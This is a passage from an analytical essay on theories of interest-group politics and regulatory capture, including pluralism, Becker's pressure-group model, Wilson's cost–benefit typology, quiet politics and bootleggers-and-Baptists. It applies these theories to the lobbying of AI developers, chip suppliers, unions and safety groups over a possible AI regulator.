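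Stigler would expect the statute itself to favor the industry. Bernstein would expect the agency to be strict at first and become more lenient once campaigners turn to other issues, perhaps a decade later. An early record of blocked releases would therefore count against Stigler's view but not Bernstein's.

Both would be less plausible if the agency repeatedly approved new frontier developers over the objections of existing ones, or if, long after the public lost interest, it kept enforcing an expensive rule that the largest companies opposed. They would also be less plausible if the companies could not agree on what to ask for and spent their money fighting one another. Other AI executives had praised one form of national regulator, but Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump to argue against one, which suggests that the companies have not agreed so far.

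## The view that many competing groups share control

The competing-groups model easily explains Zuckerberg's disagreement with the other AI executives. Companies in one industry want different things, other organized groups oppose them, and officials can use disagreements among these groups to resist pressure from any one of them. Political scientists call the classic version of this view pluralism. Pluralists accept that firms seek favorable rules and often get them, but doubt that any group can keep winning, because each victory gives the losers a reason to organize before the next decision.

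### Why a threatened interest organizes

The political scientist David Truman described the mechanism in *The Governmental Process* (1951). A change in the economy or in policy disturbs people's lives. They talk to one another, notice a shared interest and, if they care enough, form an association. The association then disturbs other people, who organize in turn, until the sides are roughly in balance again. For example, new laws on pollution, consumer protection and workplace safety prompted American businesses to form groups to defend themselves against the officials who would enforce them (Walker 1983, *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*).

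Truman also thought that people could have influence before they organized, and he called such people a potential group. For example, an official who expects car owners to revolt against a rule may drop it before any of them has heard of it. He added that most people belong to several groups at once, which gives each group's leaders a reason to avoid extreme demands that would split their members.

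Robert Dahl looked for this kind of dispersed power in New Haven, Connecticut. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he traced who got their way in actual decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. Apart from the mayor, the leaders in each field were mostly different people. Money, votes, expertise and free time were unequally spread, but people who lacked one often had another, and most citizens used little of what they had. In one working-class neighborhood, residents who normally ignored city politics organized against a developer's plan for prefabricated metal houses. They won, then withdrew from politics again.

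Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in 1962 that powerful people may keep a question from ever coming up for decision, which Dahl's method of studying decisions would miss. Truman's idea of potential groups is hard to test because whenever an official holds back, an analyst can say afterwards that the official was afraid of a group that did not exist yet.

### Who pays for the other side

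Olson's point about free riding was more damaging, because it cast doubt on whether large groups of threatened people organize at all. E. E. Schattschneider had raised another objection earlier, in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He agreed that groups compete, but thought the well-off did most of the competing. He wrote that in the pluralists' heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent", and guessed that about 90% of people could not get into the pressure-group system. The handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider* describes his book as a manifesto in defense of political parties, which, unlike pressure groups, must win over millions of people who belong to no group.

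Yet new groups kept appearing. Walker surveyed 564 national associations in 1980 and 1981, leaving out unions and individual companies. About a fifth were citizen groups, which people could join whatever their job, and half of those were founded after 1960. The survey probably exaggerates the growth, since groups that had already disbanded could not answer it. But other evidence also pointed to an increase, and Olson's theory had given little reason to expect one.

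Few citizen groups had attracted members with the kind of benefits Olson suggested, such as cheap insurance. They had found patrons instead. Walker found that 89% of citizen groups had received outside money to get started, compared with 34% of groups whose members worked mainly in for-profit businesses. In 1980 the citizen groups got 36% of their income from dues and 30% from individual donors and foundations. The business groups got 77% from dues, but some of that was also patronage, because large corporations often paid far more than other members.

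Patronage is a better answer to Olson's argument than to Schattschneider's. A few rich donors can pay for a campaign on behalf of millions of free riders, but the donors then decide which campaigns exist, and they can end a campaign by withdrawing their money. Students for a Democratic Society, the radical student movement of the 1960s, relied mainly on grants from the car workers' union. The union stopped the grants when the movement became too radical for it, and the movement's central organization collapsed almost immediately.

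Some evidence suggests that sponsored groups matter. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that histories of major policy changes mention broad advocacy groups at least as often as business groups, even though business groups outnumber and outspend them. Business was more likely to be involved in some fields, including energy and finance. These histories leave out the changes that an industry prevented, and business influence may be greatest in those cases.

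Much of the money for AI safety advocacy comes from people who made fortunes in technology. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has supported AI safety research and policy groups for about a decade. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency then valued at about $665 million. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round, in which Moskovitz invested.

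These investments make it reasonable to ask whether safety groups are independent of Anthropic. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, which would have applied to Anthropic as well. This is limited evidence of independence, because Anthropic was behind OpenAI and a pause at OpenAI's level might have benefited it. Now that Anthropic is one of the leaders, a better test is whether groups funded by its investors will oppose the bills it drafts.

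Donors may also choose groups that already agree with them. Among the associations in Walker's survey, 46% of those with government money wanted more government intervention in society, compared with 21% of the rest. Walker took this as a sign that agencies mostly sponsor groups that share their outlook. Even if patrons don't change a group's views, they affect which concerns have lobbyists. A donor who fears human extinction will pay for different work than a union whose members are losing jobs, and a freelance translator may have neither a donor nor a union to pay for lobbying.

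### How waste strengthens the opposition

Gary Becker, a Chicago economist like Stigler and Peltzman, formalized the rivalry between groups in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). His model has two groups. One receives a subsidy and the other pays for it through a tax, which could equally be a rule that raises prices. Both spend money and effort on political pressure. The result depends on each group's pressure relative to the other's, so a badly organized group can still do well if its opponents are organized even worse.

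A subsidy usually costs the people who pay for it more than its recipients gain. Economists call the difference deadweight cost. For example, if a rule raises the price of AI services, some businesses will stop buying services that they valued at more than the cost of supplying them, and nobody gains what those businesses lose. The deadweight cost per dollar transferred usually grows as the subsidy gets larger.

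Suppose a licensing rule protects AI developers from new competitors, and the businesses that use AI pay for it. Each side spends 10 cents on pressure for every dollar a year it stands to gain or lose. The users are numerous and hard to organize, so half of their spending has no effect. If the developers gain B million dollars, the rule wastes B²/100 million dollars. The government adopts the rule when the developers' pressure exceeds the users' effective pressure.

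| Gain to developers | Waste | Cost to users | Developers' pressure | Users' effective pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $25 million | $75 million | $5 million | $3.75 million |
| $100 million | $100 million | $200 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $150 million | $225 million | $375 million | $15 million | $18.75 million |

The developers can win the $50 million favor even though it costs users $75 million. At $100 million the sides are equal, and at $150 million the users win, because the waste has increased what they stand to lose, not because they have become better at organizing. If four-fifths of the users' spending were ineffective, the developers could win favors of almost $400 million, so Olson's problem still matters a great deal in Becker's theory.

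The same theory can explain a rule that benefits the public. Suppose a safety test costs developers $100 million a year and saves users $300 million in damage. The users' effective pressure is $15 million against the developers' $10 million, so the test becomes law. Becker thought that competition between groups for influence explains both why governments correct market failures and why they favor the powerful.

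Peltzman's regulator weighs firms' support against customers', but in Becker's theory officials mostly pass on the pressure they receive, and interest groups settle the policy by how much they spend and how well they spend it. In both theories, an industry can get only so much, but in Becker's the limit comes from its opponents, who push harder as the favor becomes more wasteful.

Becker later tested part of this with the economist Casey Mulligan. Taxpayers should resist a tax less when it wastes little, so governments with efficient taxes should be able to grow larger. Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, found this pattern across a broad sample of countries between 1973 and 1990. Governments that want to spend more may also choose more efficient taxes, but Becker and Mulligan concluded from evidence such as wartime spending and oil shocks that this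 did not fully explain the pattern.

Taxpayers usually know they are being taxed, but the public may not know that a weak test has let a dangerous AI model onto the market until the model causes harm. People don't spend money to prevent a loss they haven't noticed. Becker's theory therefore gives more reason to expect opposition to rules that make AI expensive than to rules that leave it unsafe.

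### Open networks and an empty center

Heclo (1978), in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment*, called the iron triangle concept "disastrously incomplete". The concept came largely from early studies of farming, water and public works, where a few participants had a direct economic interest in a narrow program. Scholars who looked for the same small groups elsewhere overlooked the outsiders who had begun to take part.

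Heclo called these larger groups issue networks, meaning loose, open and shifting sets of people who know and care about a policy question. A lobbyist or a professor whom the White House phones for a quick opinion can belong to one. The members share information and know whose arguments they have to answer, but they often disagree, and nobody is in charge. Many care more about being right than about money. Heclo argued that a president can buy off an iron triangle with material benefits, but that activists who think a policy is wrong are harder to satisfy.

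President Carter's energy plan was one of his examples. Experts with ties to conservation groups drew it up and largely bypassed the economists, which led to last-minute changes. When the plan reached Congress, tax reformers, nuclear specialists and civil rights groups interested in jobs joined the debate. Describing it as a fight between oil companies and consumers would leave out most of the participants.

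Heclo thought that issue networks overlaid iron triangles and made them less stable, but did not replace them. He also worried that the networks harmed democracy. Experts gain a reputation by finding complications and challenging accepted wisdom, so they have little reason to end an argument. Ordinary people hear one sophisticated claim after another and may end up believing none of them. An AI regulator could hear from hundreds of competing experts and still make decisions far from what most voters want.

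In *The Hollow Core* (1993), John Heinz, Edward Laumann, Robert Nelson and Robert Salisbury looked for a ruling circle among Washington's lobbyists in agriculture, energy, health and labor policy. They interviewed people at more than 300 interest groups, along with 800 lobbyists and 300 government officials, according to the American Bar Foundation.

*Lawyers' Professional and Political Networks Compared* (Heinz, 2011) describes how researchers mapped lobbyists' connections. In 1983 and 1984, they showed 776 lobbyists and lawyers a list of 72 prominent Washington representatives and asked which ones they knew well enough to count on for a small favor without a fee. Two representatives appeared close together on the map if many of the same people knew both. A broker who dealt with all sides would have appeared near the middle.

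Nobody did, and even Clark Clifford, who had advised several presidents, appeared among representatives of particular interests. This was partly because few people worked on all four subjects, so the researchers also mapped each subject separately. In energy policy they found three clusters of prominent representatives: oil, gas and coal producers and pipelines; nuclear and public power; and oil distributors and public utilities. Within each cluster, 65% to 79% of the possible connections existed, compared with at most 29% between any two clusters. Labor policy was even more divided. Employers' representatives reported 15% of the possible connections with their union counterparts, and union representatives reported only 5%.

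The maps left out government officials, who might have been the missing brokers. An earlier study by Gwen Moore had found a central circle of national leaders, most of whom held government office. But when Heinz and a colleague mapped the people who dealt with criminal justice in Chicago, they included officials and still found an empty center. They did find a center in a later study of conservative and libertarian lawyers, where Edwin Meese, a former attorney general, was one of six people connecting the factions. People with broadly similar goals seem more likely to share brokers.

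A map of which lobbyists know each other cannot show which of them get the policies they want. Two groups of lobbyists who never speak to each other may both visit the same committee chairman, who may always favor one group. Still, the study seriously challenges the view that a few well-connected lobbyists coordinate policy across Washington.

### How a settled arrangement breaks up

In 1988, the political scientist Paul Sabatier proposed that scholars study advocacy coalitions instead of agencies or industries. Members of an advocacy coalition share basic beliefs about a policy and work together for a decade or more. They can include legislators, agency staff, lobbyists, researchers and journalists. One AI coalition might include a tester at CAISI, a Senate aide and a policy manager at Anthropic, while an opposing coalition might include a different Senate aide and a lobbyist for Meta. On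 this view, officials in the same agency may belong to opposing coalitions.

Sabatier thought coalition members change their minds fairly easily about details, such as how often to inspect a plant, but rarely about their main beliefs, such as whether government should control the risk at all. Evidence can therefore improve a rule without ending the dispute. Major change usually requires an outside shock, such as an election or a disaster, that gives a weaker coalition new allies or resources. He also found that opponents tend to exaggerate each other's power and malice, which is a good reason to be cautious when AI companies and their critics accuse each other of running Washington.

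Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones accepted that one interest can control a subject for years and asked how its control ends. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) use the term "policy monopoly" for the institutions that make the policy, together with an image that leads everyone else to leave them alone. While that image lasts, the specialists can respond to small complaints with minor adjustments.

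American nuclear power is their main example. In the industry's early decades, a single commission both promoted and regulated reactors, and a joint committee of Congress protected the commission. People associated reactors with economic progress and technical skill, so few outsiders interfered. Then opponents drew attention to accidents and environmental damage. Some experts changed sides, and the opponents took their case to courts, state governments and other committees of Congress. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

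The new image drew in politicians who had never taken an interest in the subject, and their involvement attracted more attention. Baumgartner and colleagues compare this process to a landslide, where a few extra grains of sand can set off a collapse after a long build-up. Airline deregulation went much the same way after Kennedy's hearings. New laws and agencies remain after the public has lost interest, so a short burst of attention can have effects for decades.

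This version of the competing-groups model shares a lot with the closed-network model. A policy monopoly over AI might well collapse eventually, but the nuclear one lasted more than twenty years.

### What divides the interests in AI

The groups with a stake in AI policy form different alliances on different questions. The table shows the position each group would probably take on four of these questions, given its interests.

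| Question | Likely supporters | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests before release | Safety groups, some frontier developers, businesses that want trustworthy AI models | Companies that publish AI models for download, investors in start-ups |
| A federal law that displaces state AI laws | Most developers and their investors | State officials, unions, civil rights and safety groups |
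| Tighter limits on chip sales to China | Anthropic, many safety groups | Nvidia and other suppliers |
| Payment for copyrighted training data | Writers, performers, publishers and their unions | Developers of every kind |

A safety group might support Anthropic on testing and chips but oppose it on preemption. State officials are divided, since an attorney general may want to sue a developer while the governor offers it tax breaks for a data center. Unions care most about their members' work. The Teamsters have campaigned for human drivers in autonomous trucks, and the actors' union has campaigned for performers' right to refuse digital copies of themselves.

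The developers are mostly on the same side in two of the four rows. If preemption and copyright matter more to their profits than testing does, their public quarrels over testing could make the industry look more divided than it is. Companies that disagree on policy can also have financial ties. Nvidia publicly attacked Anthropic's arguments for chip export controls in the spring of 2025, and in November it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Truman expected people with ties to several groups to make politics more moderate, but companies with stakes in their rivals may also compete less than their customers would like.

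*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) gives a way to compare the strength of these groups. Callander, a political economist at Stanford, calls politics "a brutal battle between interest groups" and argues that officials respond to people who can deliver votes, directly or through donations and persuasion. A group's power depends on how many voters its businesses employ or support, how much public sympathy and money it has, and where its voters live. Frontier developers have plenty of money but few employees. Suppliers can promise jobs in particular districts. Unions have members and often sympathy, while safety groups depend heavily on their message and their donors.

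Callander thinks that the government is in a race with the AI industry, because officials often cannot learn what harm a technology does until people use it widely, and by then the industry may be strong enough to block the right rule. The cryptocurrency industry, for example, became the largest political donor in the 2024 American election cycle. Companies that lead early can also use their power against rivals by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own products. Later companies then have a reason to copy the leaders' technology instead of trying something better, so a market with many companies could still end up with one approach.

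One of Callander's remedies is to create a specialized AI agency before the industry gains more power. Another is to keep the sources of political power in separate companies, so that the firms with the most money are not also the ones with the most workers and the most public sympathy. Companies would then keep competing in politics as well as in the market, and as they lobbied against each other, they would give officials useful information about the technology.

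That last hope conflicts somewhat with another finding Callander reports from work with H. Li. When AI companies know more than the government about possible harms, more competition makes it harder for the government to get that information from them. Both could be true, because a company has good reason to tell a regulator about a fault in a rival's AI model but much less reason to mention a danger that its own models share. Competing lobbyists would therefore be least useful on risks that affect the whole industry.

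### What the view predicts for an AI agency

If the competing-groups model is right, an AI agency will face organized pressure from several directions on every important rule. Developers will oppose one another in public comments and lawsuits. The winners will change from one rule to the next, and a company that wins on testing will lose on exports or copyright.

The agency will also prompt new interest groups to form. Walker found that more than half of the national groups for older Americans in the survey formed after 1965, the year Congress created Medicare. An AI agency should likewise attract associations of auditors, test builders and business users within a few years, some with government funding. These groups will have an interest in keeping the agency alive even if the frontier developers turn against it.

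Groups that lose at the agency will take their case elsewhere. If the agency weakens a test, critics will go to state legislatures and the courts, and if it blocks a release, the developer will go to Congress or the White House. A skillful agency head could use the same openness to find allies. Heclo describes how William Coleman, a transportation secretary in the 1970s, gained more freedom to decide on landings by the supersonic Concorde by holding public hearings, which brought in people beyond the two sides already fighting over it. But a rule that any of a dozen groups can challenge may take years to come into force.

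Becker's theory also predicts that favors are more likely to survive when they don't provoke strong opposition. A license that made AI much more expensive for banks, hospitals and retailers would provoke opponents with money and lawyers. An exemption from safety testing could last much longer, because the harm might never fall on anyone in particular.

This view would be hard to defend if the same few developers won on rule after rule, including rules that unions, states or large business customers had spent heavily to oppose, or if the critics disappeared when two or three donors lost interest and nobody took their place. Disagreements among developers would not be enough to support it if they were only about how to divide the benefits of a policy that no outsider could change.

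## The view that the issue decides which account holds

People who hold the conditional model think the closed-network and competing-groups models are each right about some issues, and they try to work out which ones. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected the established airlines for about forty years. American carmakers were also well organized, yet in the 1960s Congress passed car-safety laws over their objections.

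### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory was misguided. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test it, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. He had already proposed, in 1973, an alternative that sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few people or spread over many.

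| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits are spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs are spread widely** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, describes what Wilson expected in each cell. In client politics, a small industry gains a lot and everyone else loses a little. The industry gains strong influence over its regulator, and both keep quiet so that the people who lose don't organize. If anyone complains, the industry and regulator defend the lack of competition as a way to ensure safety or prevent fraud. The closed-network model describes the same pattern, but here it applies only to client politics.

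Interest-group politics is closer to the competing-groups model. Both sides have enough at stake to organize, so the law resembles a contract between them. Neither controls the agency permanently, and each keeps trying to change the terms or goes to court.

Olson's theory has the most trouble explaining entrepreneurial politics, because under it a policy that helps many people slightly and burdens a few heavily shouldn't pass. Wilson thought such a policy could pass if a politician or campaigner drew attention to an evil, preferably one that could be tied to a particular company. The car-safety laws are an example. Sponsors have little reason to compromise, since that would weaken the campaign's moral appeal, and the law may owe as much to the campaign as to any analysis of the problem.

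In majoritarian politics nearly everyone pays and nearly everyone benefits, as with Social Security. No small group has much reason to organize, so beliefs about what government should do matter more.

A subject can change cells when the direction of policy changes. For example, creating a tax loophole is client politics, while closing one is entrepreneurial politics. Wilson also treated new policies differently from amendments. A major new policy usually needs a shift in public opinion, which often follows a dramatic event and which organized groups can't produce alone. People soon take the government's new power for granted, and later changes depend more on who gains and loses from them. Congress might therefore create an AI agency through entrepreneurial politics and then amend its powers for decades through client politics.

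### Four AI measures

Public computing grants fit client politics best. If Congress spent $1 billion a year on computing time for universities and start-ups, each of 130 million households would pay about $8 a year, while the recipients and chip suppliers would stand to gain a lot. Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) gives rivers and harbors as an example of this kind of policy. People would probably argue more about which universities and companies should get the money than about whether to spend it.

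Liability for harms mostly fits entrepreneurial politics, because developers would know that they had to pay, but most of the people an AI model will injure next year don't know that they will be injured. Cameron's *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a guide to political analysis, makes the same point about future victims of gun violence. The part of the measure that covers liability for copying fits interest-group politics, because publishers and performers already know that they have something to lose and have organizations to defend it.

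Chip export limits also fit two cells. Nvidia and other suppliers lose sales, while any gain in national security goes to the whole country, so the limits look entrepreneurial. But American developers also benefit if their Chinese competitors have fewer chips, so both sides have organized support. Loosening the limits is closer to client politics, since suppliers gain a great deal while the public bears a risk that few people notice. The administration's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell an advanced chip to approved Chinese customers fits this description.

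Licensing of large developers is the hardest measure to classify. It is entrepreneurial politics if the license makes frontier developers pay for safety work that protects everyone, but client politics if it mainly protects them from competition and users pay higher prices. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. If those smaller developers organized against the license, the dispute would become interest-group politics.

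The right cell for licensing therefore depends partly on how dangerous AI is, so two people who fully agree with Wilson could put the same bill in different cells. Someone who expects a catastrophe will see benefits for the entire population, whereas someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated will see a few companies gaining protection.

Gustavsson raised the related problem that a policy's costs and benefits depend on what one compares it with. Suppose Sweden cuts its top tax rate from 65% to 60%. The new rate still takes from a few people to help many compared with having no income tax, but it helps the few at the expense of the many compared with the old rate. Similarly, a federal AI law could raise developers' costs compared with no regulation but lower them compared with the state laws it would displace.

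Cameron's objection is more serious. Politics helps decide who bears the costs, so the distribution of costs cannot simply explain the politics. A company that wins an exemption shifts costs onto others, and an analyst who classifies the finished law may only be recording who won. Cameron instead sorts issues by which sides have effective organizations. This is easier to check in advance, but it doesn't explain why those sides organized.

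Wilson's table is most useful for predicting opposition to a specific draft, before anyone knows the result. It is much less useful for classifying a whole subject, such as "AI regulation", because one bill can contain a license, a grant and a limit on liability.

### When nobody is watching

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, sorts issues by salience, or how much attention they get from the public and the press. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) quotes his main claim that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

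When few voters are watching, legislators tend to defer to companies that understand a technical subject. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, argued that managers get their influence more from this deference and skilled lobbying than from campaign donations. When voters care about an issue, a legislator who defers to business risks losing the next election. Companies then have to find allies and persuade the public, as other groups do.

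Executive pay in Switzerland followed this pattern. After Swissair collapsed in 2001, the public learned how much managers were earning even at failed companies. Campaigners started an initiative against "fat cats" in 2006 and collected the 100,000 signatures they needed. Business opposed it, but 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013.

Evidence from the United States supports this view. Mark Smith studied more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, and found that it tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. According to American Affairs, the issues that unite American businesses are often highly salient, which gives politicians an electoral reason to resist business demands. An industry's unity may therefore be a poor measure of its power. Companies could do better on issues that attract little public attention and matter to only two or three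 of them.

Companies still win some highly publicized fights. Swiss companies helped defeat a proposed inheritance tax by warning that it would drive away investment. German banks deliberately drew attention to European rules on how much capital they had to hold. They argued that strict rules would leave small businesses short of credit, and the EU loosened the requirements. British companies gave similar economic warnings about Brexit and lost. The evidence supports a weaker version of Culpepper's claim, that publicity removes companies' default advantage but doesn't make them lose.

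Salience can also vary within a subject. Morgan and Ibsen describe how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary campaigned noisily on culture and immigration while it made quiet deals with foreign manufacturers. In AI, voters might argue about job losses while an agency and a few developers settle the amount of computing power above which an AI model must be tested. Even if developers lost a public argument over whether to have tests, they could still get their way on what the tests cover.

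A Pew poll cited by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found that 57% of Americans considered AI's risks to society high, while 25% considered its benefits high. Such concern does not necessarily make AI a salient issue, because voters can hold that opinion without choosing a candidate based on it.

Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, tested whether a scandal changes both opinion and salience. They surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and later assigned some of them to read news coverage of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. In all four countries, the coverage increased support for regulating technology companies and made the issue matter more to readers. It also made readers angrier, which helped explain the change in their views.

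The random assignment gives good reason to think that the coverage caused these changes, but in a survey the story doesn't have to compete with other news for people's attention. A survey also can't show whether legislators would act. In *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that scandals can help pass laws that would normally fail, because they make it embarrassing for legislators to help the lobbyists. Prospect's review of the book notes that even the 2008 financial crisis was not enough on its own to secure strong regulation. A serious AI accident might not be enough either, unless somebody could point to a company that had done wrong.

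Publicity can also divide an industry. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes how Britain's largest banks responded after the government decided to impose structural reforms on them. Once the banks expected to lose the general argument, they stopped defending their shared interests, and each lobbied over the problems of its own structure. Governments can then play companies off against one another. Disagreement among AI developers might therefore result from public attention and could fade with it.

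### Bootleggers and Baptists

An industry may not need silence if somebody more respectable is making its case. The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. His example was American laws that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

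The Baptists and the bootleggers don't need to meet or like each other. The Baptists give politicians a public justification for the law, and the bootleggers gain from keeping it in force. Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists* summarizes the theory as the claim that regulation tends to emerge and last when economic and moral interests support the same goal. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle wrote that companies and workers look to regulators to protect them from competitors, new technology and losses that threaten their profits or jobs. A well-drafted rule can provide this protection while appearing to serve the public. Yandle called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

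The R Street Institute casts AI safety groups as the Baptists and the largest developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, and that some companies may share their concerns, but argues that fierce competition gives developers a commercial motive to support regulation. Leadership at the frontier has moved among five or six companies, and quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Expensive rules could ease some of that pressure by raising rivals' costs, and public fear of AI makes the rules easier to defend. The institute prefers private governance through insurers, standards bodies and competing assessors.

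The theory fits the dispute over downloadable AI models fairly well. Safety groups worry about these models because developers can't recall downloaded copies. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models kept on their own servers, so restrictions on downloadable ones would also weaken their competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies have similar ideas about federal regulation. It also quotes a former White House adviser, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who fears that researchers would suffer if they lost access to Chinese models.

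Other evidence fits less well with the idea that OpenAI and Anthropic mainly want to burden smaller rivals. In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that was weaker than the version Anthropic had endorsed a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's preference for the weaker bill would be odd if that were its aim, unless the extra requirements fell mostly on OpenAI itself. Bills that exempt small developers are also a poor way to raise their costs.

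The alliance has not been stable either. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that companies spent 2023 calling themselves "pro-regulation" and changed their message as political power shifted. By September 2025 they were mostly asking for infrastructure, government purchases of AI and light regulation, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Bootleggers who profit from a law don't usually stop supporting it when a friendlier government takes office. The companies' behavior is easier to explain if they prefer few rules but turn to writing them when they expect regulation anyway, a motive that the R Street Institute also mentions.

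Safety groups that agree with Anthropic on testing still objected to its leaked draft bill, so Yandle's theory is best applied to a bill's individual clauses. A safety group may make the moral case for an audit while a developer quietly supplies the wording on who chooses the auditor.

An alliance can also produce a good rule. Sunday closing laws may have reduced drinking, and a safety test can be useful even if a developer profits from it.

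### What counts as proof of capture

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of regulation, thought that scholars were finding capture far too easily. Regulation nearly always helps somebody, so a researcher who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a standard of proof with three parts:

- Define the public interest clearly enough that evidence or argument could show the definition to be wrong.
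- Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry intended the shift and acted to get it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They also require the policy to favor the industry "consistently or repeatedly", so one bad decision isn't enough. A motive isn't enough either. If a man is murdered a few days after arguing with his son, the police should talk to the son, but the argument alone doesn't prove his guilt.

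One of the most quoted pieces of evidence for capture fails this test. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would grow more sympathetic to railroads as it got older. The letter shows only what Olney predicted, so a researcher would still have to find out what the commission did.

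The Federal Radio Commission's refusal to expand the broadcast spectrum in 1927 is another example. Every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision, so the broadcasters had little need to apply pressure. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence that existing stations had captured the commission, even though the decision meant they would face fewer competitors.

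Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the closest American case to full proof, but that the evidence that the airlines' own actions caused the board's policies remains incomplete. This weakens the case for treating the board as a settled example of Stigler's theory, although the harm to travelers is well documented.

The June 2026 executive order on AI shows how hard the standard is to meet. Some industry officials had pushed for a shorter maximum review period, and the final order cut it from 90 days to 30, but Trump may have wanted a cut anyway. Anyone who called the change capture would also have to explain why 90 days of review would serve the public better than 30. The 27 mechanisms that Birhane and colleagues found in news articles are mostly evidence of what companies did, which is only part of what a claim of capture requires.

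#### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Carpenter and Moss distinguish degrees of capture by asking whether the public would be better off without the regulation. Let B be its benefits, K its ordinary costs and C the loss from capture. If any positive net benefit justifies keeping a rule, capture is weak when

B − K − C > 0

and strong when the result is negative. Suppose an AI testing program would prevent $300 million in damage a year and cost $100 million to run. If companies weaken the tests so that they prevent only $250 million in damage, C is $50 million. The program still provides a net benefit of $150 million, so this is weak capture. If the weakened tests prevent only $50 million in damage, C is $250 million and the public loses $50 million a year. That is strong capture, and Congress should repeal or replace the program unless it can repair it.

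In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter suspect that some weak capture is common and strong capture is rare. If they are right, evidence that developers influence an AI agency would usually be a reason to improve the agency rather than abolish it.

Corrosive capture occurs when companies make rules or enforcement weaker than the statute intended or the public interest requires. The term describes the direction of the change, and the capture itself can be weak or strong. Moss and Carpenter think it is now probably more common than the entry barriers that worried Stigler. Deregulation is a poor remedy when the problem is weak enforcement.

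Preemption is one way to weaken regulation. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. A federal AI law that displaced strict state rules and put little in their place could have the same effect. To call that capture, a critic would have to show that the state rules were worth keeping and that companies caused Congress to displace them. Carpenter and Moss also think that weakening a rule through an elected legislature is less likely to count as capture than weakening it inside an agency, because voters can punish legislators.

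Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases. This problem is larger if Culpepper is right that companies have most influence on questions that reporters and opponents ignore, because those questions will also leave the fewest records. A lack of proof that a developer influenced an obscure testing threshold is therefore weak evidence that it didn't. It would be reasonable to demand the full standard of proof before abolishing an agency, but to accept much weaker evidence before requiring officials to publish their meetings.

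### When the president decides

All these theories give a large role to legislators, agencies or organized groups. *Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) argues that presidents increasingly regulate the economy themselves, bypassing Congress and the agencies.

In presidential regulation, the president uses powers that come directly from the Constitution or that Congress granted, often in very broad terms. Courts have less room to review these actions than an agency's. The president also avoids most of the procedures that agencies must follow, including notice and comment, as Jotwell's review of the article emphasizes. Telling an agency how to use its own powers is a different, older practice, although the two can be hard to separate.

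Meyer and Sitaraman give four reasons for the change. Polarization has made it harder for Congress to pass laws. Lawyers on the right and the left have developed broader theories of presidential power. The Supreme Court has made ambitious agency rules harder to defend. Courts defer to presidents on foreign affairs and national security, and many economic questions can be described as either. AI fits this last reason especially well, because the same AI model can be a consumer product and a security risk.

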